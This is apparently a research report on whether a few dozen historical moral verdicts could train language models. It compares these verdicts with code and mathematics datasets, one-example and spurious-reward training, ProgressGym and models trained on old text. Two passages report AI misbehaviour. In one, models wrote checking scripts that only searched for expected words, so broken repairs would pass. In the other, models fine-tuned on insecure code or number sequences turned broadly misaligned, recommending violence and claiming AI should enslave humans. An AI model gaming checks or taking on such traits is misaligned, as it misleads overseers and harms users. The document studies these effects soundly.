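The common textbook formula for uncertainty is misleading with so few cases. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If all 20 answers out of 20 are right, the margin is zero, which would mean that the method never errs. For 17 out of 20, the range is 69 to 101 per cent. Miller recommends this approach, with an adjustment for grouped questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the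 true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and the adjustment for groups did not fix the problem in small samples. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 64 to 95 per cent for 17 out of 20.

These limits also hold only if the cases are a random sample of the questions the developer cares about. The published lists over-represent uncontroversial cases, so an error rate below 14 per cent on them would be weak evidence of a similar rate on questions people still dispute.

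### Picking the best of many methods

The 14 per cent limit holds for one method that the developer chose before looking at the scores. If the developer tries many methods and keeps one with a perfect score, it is more likely that a poor method was kept because of luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye and take a good archer's place.

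Twenty independent cases are enough to weed out methods that guess at random, since fewer than one in a million would get them all right. But a method that is wrong 20 per cent of the time has a chance of 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent, of getting all 20 right, so about twelve out of 1,000 such methods would have a perfect score.

The general result takes three steps, which the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) set out:

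1. A method with an error rate above ε gets all n independent cases right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). Here e is the constant 2.718.
2. If there are K methods, the probability that at least one such bad method has a perfect score is at most K × e^(−εn).
3. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives the limit.

ε = (ln K + ln 20) / n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 20 comes from the 5 per cent, which is one in 20. With K = 1,000 and n = 20, the limit is (6.9 + 3.0)/20, or about 50 per cent. So if a developer tries 1,000 methods and one gets all 20 cases right, the theory guarantees only that its error rate is below about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing yes-or-no questions by coin flip. Without the approximation in the first step, the limit falls to 39 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent would require 199 independent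 cases under the simpler formula.

The limit is a worst case, and the winning method may be much better. Seldin also points out that similar methods tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so 1,000 slight variations on one set of instructions are less of a problem than 1,000 unrelated methods. But the second and third steps depend on the first, which fails if the cases are linked, because a bad method that happens to be right about slavery is then more likely to be right about serfdom too.

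The usual theorem also assumes that at least one of the methods is perfect, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes as a very strong assumption. It may well be false here, because some of the later verdicts could be wrong. If the best of the 1,000 methods makes mistakes, the guaranteed limit on its error rate is its observed error rate plus √((ln K + ln 20)/(2n)). For 20 cases, the added term is again about 50 percentage points, so a best method with three mistakes would have a limit of 65 per cent.

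### One bit per label

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so twenty labels carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. There are far more possible rules than that. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are about 1.2 × 10^21 strings of just ten characters from a standard set of 128. Picking one of them takes 70 bits, so twenty labels would leave, on average, about 10^15 strings for each possible set of answers. Most of those strings are gibberish, but stating a moral principle takes more than ten characters.

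A label carries less than one bit of information when it is predictable. On a list made up only of moral transitions, the rule "side against custom" predicts every label, so the labels add no information. If a developer includes four cases in which custom turned out to be right among the 24, the labels carry an average of about 0.65 bits each, or 15.6 bits in total. The historical texts contain far more information than this, but a learning algorithm depends on the labels to determine which of the arguments in those texts to accept.

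This is why shortcut rules are hard to exclude. For example, the rules "side with the critics of custom" and "condemn practices that badly hurt some people for the benefit of others" both imply that slavery and child labour are wrong. But they give different verdicts on compulsory sterilisation in 1906, when its supporters were the critics of custom. A developer whose list has no such case cannot tell from the scores which rule a model has learned.

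A large model can also fit its training cases without learning a rule that works on new ones. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the correct label for a string of 100 zeros and ones depended on whether ten hidden positions contained an even number of ones. A small language model trained on 100,000 examples labelled all of them correctly but scored only 50.7 per cent on new strings, about what guessing would achieve.

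A preference for simple rules would have helped there. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson connects the mathematics of the previous section to Occam's razor. There are few short rules, so one that fits many cases is unlikely to do so by luck. But in the moral case the shortcut, "side with the critics of custom", is itself very short. It would keep giving the right answer on further moral transitions, as the theory predicts for more cases of the same kind. The theory doesn't explain why the rule succeeds or predict what happens when the critics are wrong.

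### The reply from prior knowledge

The strongest reply to all this is that a modern language model assigns some rules much higher probability than others before it is given any labels, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of text, including a great deal of moral argument. Picking out a rule that the model already considers fairly probable takes fewer than 70 bits.

The theory allows for this. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a version in which each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), its plausibility before the data come in. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln K. For a method that gets every case right, the limit becomes

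(ln(1/P(h)) + ln 20) / n

If the model gave the winning rule a prior probability of one half, the limit on the rule's error rate after 20 perfect answers is (0.7 + 3.0)/20, or 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one method among 1,000.

Singhal and colleagues show how well this can work in practice. In each of 13 tasks, they took 200 examples labelled by a hidden rule and showed half of them to a language model, which could propose up to five programs. They kept the program that did best on the other half. GPT-5-Thinking, when it could run code, reached 100 per cent on new examples in ten of the tasks. One of these was to recognise 100-digit prime numbers. In a recorded attempt, the model tried a few simple rules about digits, then remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method from number theory.

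The system already knew the test and used the few hundred labels to work out when to apply it, rather than deriving number theory from them. In another task, the labels came from SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input, and the same system scored 50.1 per cent. Presumably nothing in the examples hinted at which function to try. Two hundred labels were therefore enough only for a rule the model was ready to guess.

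Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) measured the value of prior knowledge in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They used 150 to 300 labelled comments to search for a prompt (a written instruction) that would make a language model recognise hate speech. They then calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate, which depended partly on the probability a language model assigned to each prompt. When that model had no context, the limit was 88 per cent. When they gave it a short introduction explaining that the prompt was for detecting hate speech, the limit fell to 47 per cent. The actual error rate on new comments was 11 per cent, far below even the lower limit.

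Twenty cases would still have been too few for a guarantee. The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?", and even with the helpful introduction the model gave those exact words a probability of about one in 37 million. With that probability and 20 perfect answers, the formula above gives an upper limit of 102 per cent on the error rate, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

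The drawback of this reply for moral questions is that most of the answer comes from the model's initial expectations. Suppose a model initially assigns 90 per cent probability to the rule about hurting people for others' benefit and 10 per cent to siding with the critics of custom. If the developer trains it on 20 cases where both rules give the right verdict, the labels favour neither rule, so a model that updates correctly stays at 90 and 10. It will do well on new questions because it was mostly right to begin with. A model that started at 10 and 90 would get the same perfect score on the 20 cases and still assign 90 per cent to the shortcut of siding with the critics.

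The formula with P(h) also requires that the prior probabilities do not depend on the test cases. Priors from a current language model badly violate this condition, because its training data includes thousands of books that condemn slavery and records how the argument ended. The high prior probability it gives a rule that condemns slavery partly reflects the same verdicts the developer wants to use as evidence, so the developer would be counting them twice.

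A historical language model avoids the double counting if no later text has leaked into its training data. But its prior comes from the writers of its time, most of whom accepted slavery, so it may favour the wrong rules. If it gave the right rule a prior probability of one in a million, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 84 per cent after 20 perfect answers. Prior knowledge is therefore least likely to make up for the shortage of cases when the model has not already seen the later verdicts.

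## Feedback in code and mathematics, and training on few examples

The limits in the previous section shrink quickly as cases accumulate. Developers who train models on code and mathematics have hundreds of thousands or even millions of cases, far more than moral history can provide. But some language models have improved a great deal after training on a single problem, and if moral reasoning worked the same way, the shortage of cases would matter much less.

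### How many tasks developers have

In mathematics, most of the problems come from machine translation. A model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check any proposed proof. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) produced 1.64 million formal statements this way for Goedel-Prover, a model that writes proofs. They then trained a series of provers, adding each one's new proofs to the training data for the next. Each one proved many statements that the earlier ones could not.

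AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained on 80 million machine-translated statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. When Google DeepMind announced the system in 2024, it described about one million original problems, so a typical problem must have supplied dozens of versions among the 80 million statements.

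For code, the main source is GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a *pull request*, which often comes with a description of the problem and tests for the solution. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned such requests into training tasks. The researchers began with about 33.3 million requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them down to about one million good candidates. For each candidate, an AI agent set up the program as it was before the change and wrote a script to check whether the problem was fixed. The researchers accepted the script only if it failed on the old version and passed on the new one. This produced 807,693 tasks, which they believe is the largest collection of its kind.

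Other recent collections are smaller but still contain far more examples than moral history does. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 100,000 checked tasks in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 in twelve programming languages.

Developers can also make new tasks whenever they want. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system with three task generators. One makes small edits that a model must repair, another plants larger faults and produces a complaint like one from a real user, and the third produces tasks in which the model must build a multi-file program from a specification. If a developer breaks a working program on purpose, the original version shows that a solution exists.

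### Defects in the checks

The tasks are not independent. Chen and colleagues took theirs from 52,960 code repositories (each holding one project's files), an average of about 15 tasks per repository. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a small core of repositories supplies most of the checkable tasks in popular languages such as Python and Java. Two repairs to the same program may require the same knowledge, much as two reforms by Buxton's circle may use the same argument.

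If we treat each repository as a lineage, assume all are the same size, and give results within a repository the 0.6 correlation used earlier for moral cases, the 807,693 tasks are worth about 85,000 independent ones. Even if a model always got all or none of a repository's tasks right, they would be worth about 53,000. In practice the number is lower, because repositories differ in size and many share libraries and programming habits. But it would have to fall by a factor of several thousand to reach the dozen or so lineages of moral history.

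Bad checks are a more serious problem. When Chen and colleagues asked AI models to write the checking scripts, some models wrote scripts that searched the program's text for the words that the correct repair would add, instead of running the program. Such a script fails on the old version and passes on the new one, as required, but it would also accept a repair that contains the right words and doesn't work. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85 per cent of cases, but only 77.8 per cent did so without this shortcut, so about one in twelve of the apparently good scripts relied on it. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model read each script and reject those that only search for text.

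Some errors remain. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous task descriptions, faulty set-ups and tests that did not match the stated problem. They built an AI judge to find low-quality tasks, but it agreed with human labels only 78.7 per cent of the time. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* adds that a carelessly built pipeline can accept a task whose tests never run.

Human checking can leave many faulty tests in a benchmark. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how researchers built SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability. They collected pull requests from Python projects, kept those where at least one test failed before the change and passed afterwards, and had software engineers remove vague problems and tests that were too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At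 least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

A set of 20 moral transitions with the same error rate would contain about three wrong verdicts. OpenAI could find the bad tests because a correct program works even if a test rejects it, but nobody can check a moral verdict by running it.

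### The comparison with moral history

| | Code | Mathematics | Moral history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 800,000 in one collection | 80 million statements for one system | 12 to 30 practices |
| Separate origins | About 53,000 repositories | About one million original problems | About 12 lineages at most |
| Possible answers | Any program | Any proof, or any number | Usually two |
| Wait for a verdict | Usually seconds or minutes | Usually seconds or minutes | At least 30 years |
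| New tasks on demand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong labels | Common, but developers can find many of them | Rare with a proof checker | Unknown |

A model may learn very little from answering the same question about slavery a million times, even though a developer can score every attempt.

Many developers use a training algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares each score with the average for that question. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the scores have no effect. A current chatbot would condemn slavery in all eight attempts, and a model trained only on texts from before 1750 might defend it in all eight. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem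 by removing tasks that are too easy or too hard for their starting model. A developer with 800,000 tasks can do this and still have enough left for training.

The small number of possible answers is another problem, because a model that reasons badly can reach the right one by chance. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards that depended on its final answers and not on how it reasoned. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so bad reasoning will rarely produce the right one.

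Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a question. It reasons well and gets the right answer in 100 of them, and reasons badly and guesses in the other 900. On an AIME problem, about one of the bad attempts would earn a reward. On a yes-or-no moral question, about 450 would, so the algorithm would reinforce more than four bad arguments for every good one.

The wait for a verdict matters mainly for questions that are still open. If a developer asks a model in 2026 whether it is wrong to farm fish, and society's view changes next year, the thirty-year minimum for a moral transition means there would be no label until 2057. A developer who uses past transitions doesn't have to wait, but has to deal with leakage.

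A developer can also invent a new moral dilemma in a minute, but has to supply the verdict. In mathematics, even a wrong translation of a problem into Lean can be useful. If a model turns a problem about positive numbers into one about all numbers, the new statement may or may not be provable, but Lean will still reject an invalid proof of it. A historian who misreads what a society came to believe, however, produces a wrong label.

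### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training it instead on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one produced the same score.

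Training on another problem from the set alone worked about as well, even though the problem was easy. The pressure of the wind on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model had to find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8 per cent of its attempts. The answer key gave 12.8, so the only label the model trained on was slightly wrong.

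At each training step, the researchers gave the model 128 copies of the problem and scored eight answers to each, 1,024 in total. Within 100 steps the model almost always gave the listed answer, but its scores on other problems kept rising long afterwards. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, its reasoning about the sail became gibberish in several languages, though its reasoning on the test problems remained readable.

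Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training the model on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much its success rate on each had varied during training. In this sense the experiment used far more than one example. But the choice of problem didn't matter very much. When they trained on other problems one at a time, most raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the key, which still raised it by 18 points, and one that was too hard, which raised it by 9.

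Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement from some problems, and a large part of the gain from the full set, came from the model learning to present its answer in the required format. They found that the sail problem gave an extra gain beyond that. The effect was much smaller in another family of models. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent with the sail problem, although the full set raised it only to 43.2.

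The researchers then changed the label. The scores below are the best that the Qwen model reached in each case.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| Reward for the listed answer, 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Reward for the more accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Reward for a wrong answer, 4 | 57.0 |
| Reward for an absurdly large number | 64.4 |
| No reward for any answer, only pressure to vary the output | 63.4 |

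Over two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not require a right answer. The wrong answer 4 did more harm than the absurdly large number, presumably because the model sometimes produced 4 and was rewarded for it, but never produced the large number. This is a problem for moral labels, because a model can easily produce the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, which makes a mistaken label more like the 4.

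*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any single natural one. The researchers could tell which problems were good only because they could measure the results in each subject. A developer hoping to write an equally rich moral problem would need a similar way to measure results.

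### Small sets of worked solutions

Two projects from 2025 trained larger models on small sets of mathematics problems, about 800 for LIMO and 1,000 for s1. Both reported strong results on competition problems. These small sets required a lot of selection; s1, for example, chose its 1,000 problems from about 59,000.

Each problem also came with a long worked solution, which the model learned to imitate step by step and which gave it much more information than a yes-or-no verdict would. A developer could write out similar arguments against slavery, but the model would then learn the developer's idea of good moral reasoning, and the historical verdict would add almost nothing.

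### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers included things like recommendations of violence, praise for Nazi ideology or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. After the same training, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

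The researchers then trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the training examples seem to reveal. A model that learns to add flaws to code without telling the user may be learning to act like someone who wishes people harm.

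The examples don't need to look harmful. Betley and colleagues got a weaker version of the effect by training on number sequences written by another model that had been told to be evil. Many of these numbers had grim associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences could still make a model misaligned after researchers had removed such numbers.

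In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. This resembles the kind of training this report considers. Training on a few hundred old names evidently led the model to imitate the whole period, including opinions that the names did not contain.

These experiments are evidence that examples can change a model a great deal even when they are not independent. All 6,000 coding tasks taught much the same lesson, and their effective sample size as evidence about human values was close to zero. A couple of dozen moral verdicts might likewise be enough to make a model behave more like a reformer in general. But GPT-4o had already read about Nazi ideology, so it did not have to work it out from insecure code. The training made it more likely to express what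 it had read. A model could likewise become a reformer by imitating one, and it would then support Robert Owen's views on marriage as readily as his views on child labour.

### When the wrong rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how much the right answers matter in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger relative of Wang and colleagues' model, on a large set of mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on the same 500-problem test.

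| Rule for giving a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The answer is in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip, which gives no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rewarding answers by coin flip or rewarding wrong answers gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The one-example method also usually failed when Shao and colleagues repeated it on these other model families.

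They suspect that the Qwen models already had useful habits that almost any training would strengthen. One was writing a short computer program while working on a problem, even though the model couldn't run it. Before training, 65 per cent of the model's answers contained code. Of those, 60.9 per cent were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the answers without code. After training, even with spurious rewards, about 90 per cent or more of its answers contained code.

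More frequent use of code can't be the whole explanation. If the success rates with and without code stayed the same and every answer contained code, the score would rise 11.5 points to 60.9 per cent. Training with the coin flip raised it by 21.4 points. Either the model also got better at using code, or the training strengthened other habits as well.

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the strengthening effect of random rewards to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change a behaviour's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20 per cent increase. A behaviour with a probability of 2 per cent can then rise to at most 2.4 per cent. For a behaviour at 90 per cent, the limit would be 108 per cent, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push both probabilities up and down, but the limit holds back increases only in the rare behaviour, so common behaviours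 tend to become more common over many updates.

Other researchers explain the result differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and inverted rewards and attributes the result to data contamination, meaning that the Qwen models had probably seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believe the Qwen models had not seen, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's output is.

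Shao and colleagues' own results give some support to the contamination explanation. On the 2024 AIME questions, rewarding the models by coin flip raised the score by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which people wrote after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Memorization of the 2024 questions would explain this, but 30 questions a year are too few to be sure.

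All of these explanations involve *elicitation*, which means bringing out an ability or disposition that a model already has rather than teaching it a new one. The model had either learned to reason with code or memorised the answers before the rewards began. Shao and colleagues limit this claim to the amounts of computing that open-source developers typically use. Longer training may well teach new skills, as it seems to have done for the successive provers of Lin and colleagues, but those provers had more than a million statements to learn from.

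A developer with 20 moral cases is therefore much closer to the position of Wang and colleagues than to that of Google DeepMind. The cases could help a model that already reasons well about morality to do so more consistently, as Shulman suggested. But they could just as easily strengthen another habit, since a current model could earn the reward just by remembering how the argument over slavery ended. A model trained only on old texts can't do that, but training on the cases could make it more conventional if such training mostly amplifies what is already common.

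### Why large tests were necessary

These findings required hundreds of fresh test questions. Wang and colleagues could tell that one example was enough because they tested the model on 500 other problems. Shao and colleagues could compare rewarding correct answers with rewarding by coin flip. The difference was 7.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points on a test of 500 problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

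Suppose a developer trains a model on slavery and tests it on one case from each of the other eleven lineages. A difference of 7.7 points on that test is less than one case, so the developer would have almost no chance of telling whether the model had learned from the historical verdict or would have improved just as much if trained on a coin flip instead.

Asking a model each question many times would not make up for having only eleven cases. Wang and colleagues ran the AIME tests, which have only 30 questions each, eight times to get steadier scores. Repetition reduces the noise from a model's varying answers to the same question, but not the uncertainty about how it would do on other questions, which is the larger worry with so few cases.

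A very large effect would still be visible with eleven independent cases. A model with a true success rate of 36 per cent would get eight or more right only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so a jump to eight would be good evidence of improvement. But on yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses gets about half right, so it would get eight or more right about 11 per cent of the time, and a model that always sides against custom would get all eleven right.

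The controls used in the mathematics experiments are also hard to copy with moral cases. Wang and colleagues changed the label, the problem and the training algorithm one at a time, and tested the model again after each change, to learn which part of the training mattered. A developer who did this with eleven moral cases would soon have tried dozens of versions on the same small test, and the best score would partly reflect luck. Holding some cases back for a final check would leave even fewer for training and the earlier tests.

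## Experiments with language models trained on historical text

The fullest attempt to train models on moral history is probably ProgressGym, a set of texts, models and tests that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024. They worry that chatbots learn present-day moral mistakes and then reinforce them in their users. A chatbot built in 1750, for example, could have made slavery seem even more normal. They therefore want training methods that track how values change over time instead of copying the values of a single moment.

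### Nine centuries of text

The collection contains 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English. About two-thirds by length comes from one database of legal documents, and the rest is mostly books and pamphlets. The mix of documents changes over time, so two centuries can seem to have different values partly because the collection has more sermons from one and more court rulings from the other. Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

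The researchers made a model for each of nine centuries by further training Llama 3, a modern language model from Meta, on that century's texts. They then trained each model to follow instructions, using about 3,000 sample conversations that GPT-4, another modern model, had classified as timeless and morally neutral. They did this at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which gives the 18 models that Qiu and colleagues report. Each model has one version from before the sample conversations and one from after, for 36 versions in total. The experiments used only the smaller size, so they involved just nine historical models.

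Modern text influenced all of these models. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mainly modern text, while the whole historical collection has about 10 billion. The researchers also used a modern model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors in the historical texts and to put old English and foreign languages into modern English. One published sample, dated 1269, is about St Francis of Assisi and begins with a modern transcriber's note.

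A sample answer about God and the king from the larger thirteenth-century model shows the modern influence: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". Someone who believed that God appointed the king would hardly say that he is "often considered" to be. Qiu and colleagues report that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

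### Turning a model's values into numbers

The researchers measure a model's values with 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, such as honesty, loyalty and traditional versus modern worldview. In one question, a student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept this or tell the professor about a family tragedy and ask for another chance. They put each question in several wordings and record how likely the model is to give a particular answer. They then combine these likelihoods into one score for each dimension.

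The program compares two models by *cosine similarity*, which equals 1 when their 19 numbers are in the same proportions. Models with quite different values can still score close to 1. For example, if one model puts honesty first 60 per cent of the time and loyalty first 40 per cent, and another does the reverse, their similarity on those two dimensions is 0.92.

The dimensions are broad tendencies and don't include verdicts on particular practices, such as slavery or the exclusion of women from voting. ProgressGym therefore doesn't use moral transitions as delayed labels, although it treats later values as the standard.

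### Following, predicting and co-evolving

ProgressGym has three tasks. In the first, *Follow*, the program goes through the centuries in order. At each step, the historical model answers the questions, and the program trains a separate AI on those answers and scores it on its similarity to the historical model. The maximum total score is 8.

The *Predict* task uses the same procedure but also compares the AI with later centuries. For each century, the program takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. Qiu and colleagues give the maximum score as 45. Every comparison includes the twenty-first century, so an AI that held twenty-first-century values throughout would get the maximum score without predicting anything. This is a serious weakness because all the historical models come from Llama 3, which had learned modern values before the experiment.

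In *Coevolve*, the AI can also influence people, whom the historical model represents. At each step the program trains this model first on the next century's answers, which represent ordinary moral change, and then on the AI's answers. The score, again out of 45, depends on how close the simulated people come to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues tested three simple methods, which differ in the preferences they train the AI on. *Lifelong* training uses the current century's preferences. *First-order extrapolation* extends a straight line through the preferences of the last two centuries to predict those of the next. *Second-order extrapolation* fits a parabola to the preferences of the last three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead.

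Suppose the seventeenth-century model scores −1 on some practice, meaning acceptance, and the models for the next two centuries score +1, meaning condemnation. A straight line through the last two scores predicts +1 for the twentieth century. A parabola through all three bends back down and reaches −5 in the twenty-first. The formula in the appendix to the ProgressGym paper would then have the program train the AI on five copies of the preference for accepting the practice, because the parabola fits two centuries of steady condemnation as the peak of a change.

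The researchers combined each method with two standard training techniques. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model that imitates people's ratings supplies the rewards. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the AI directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the table, "continued" means each century's training built on the previous century's, and "fresh" means it started again from the initial model.

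| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continued | 3.579 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 |
| Lifelong, fresh | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 |
| First-order, continued | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 |
| First-order, fresh | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 |
| Second-order, continued | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 |
| Second-order, fresh | 6.753 | 6.624 | 29.489 | 29.807 |

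The very low scores probably reflect broken models more than bad values, because a model got zero for any round where repeated training had left it unable to give usable answers. On Coevolve, second-order extrapolation with DPO scored highest, at 38.959, just ahead of lifelong training with RLHF at 38.645. With RLHF, both kinds of extrapolation broke the model before it could finish that task.

With DPO, the more reliable training method, copying the current century scored higher on forecasting than either forecasting method did. The methods also rank in nearly the same order on Predict as on Follow, so Predict seems to measure little that Follow doesn't. The published results don't include an AI that never changes for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 7.034 out of 8 is a good score. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

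### Nine linked time points

ProgressGym has thousands of questions but only nine points in time, and each century's writers learned from the previous century's. If the values of neighbouring centuries have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further century between them, the nine centuries have an effective sample size of about 3.5. The second-order method uses three centuries of history to predict two centuries ahead, so only five of its predictions can be checked against the data, and these overlap.

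Asking more questions would measure each century's values more precisely but wouldn't add any centuries. Dividing the text by decade would give about 80 time points, but neighbouring decades are even more alike than neighbouring centuries. Nearly all the text is in English, so all nine centuries of text describe a single tradition.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that extrapolating a trend can't produce a new idea. A forecasting method can predict that concern for fairness will keep rising, but many moral transitions involved concepts that earlier writers lacked or rarely used. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems might instead help with moral philosophy directly. This approach would rely on the model's reasoning and use the historical record mainly as a check.

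### Models that start from old text

The other approach is to train a model from scratch on old text, so that it has no modern knowledge to suppress. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. As of April 2026, talkie was the largest such model its makers knew of. TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, is smaller, and its training text ends earlier. According to daily.dev, Ranke-4B is a family of models from researchers at the University of Zurich, with training text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

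Two independent projects use other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a set of three Polish models.

| Model | Language | Intended end of text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
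| Ranke-4B | English | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |

All of these models are weak by current standards. On two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, talkie scores about as well as or somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. TypewriterLM does worse than talkie. Bad scans are one reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

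### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage of later text into the training data is hard to prevent, even with filtering. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later documents got through. An early 7-billion-parameter version correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

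An early version of TypewriterLM, whose training text was supposed to end in 1913, generated an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 that credited it with abolishing segregation, expanding freedom of choice and removing barriers to education. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library catalogue can date a whole series by its first year, so volumes from the late twentieth century passed the filter. In a test on segregation, this leak would be worse than one about a battle or an election, because the model had learned from an approving account of the reform itself.

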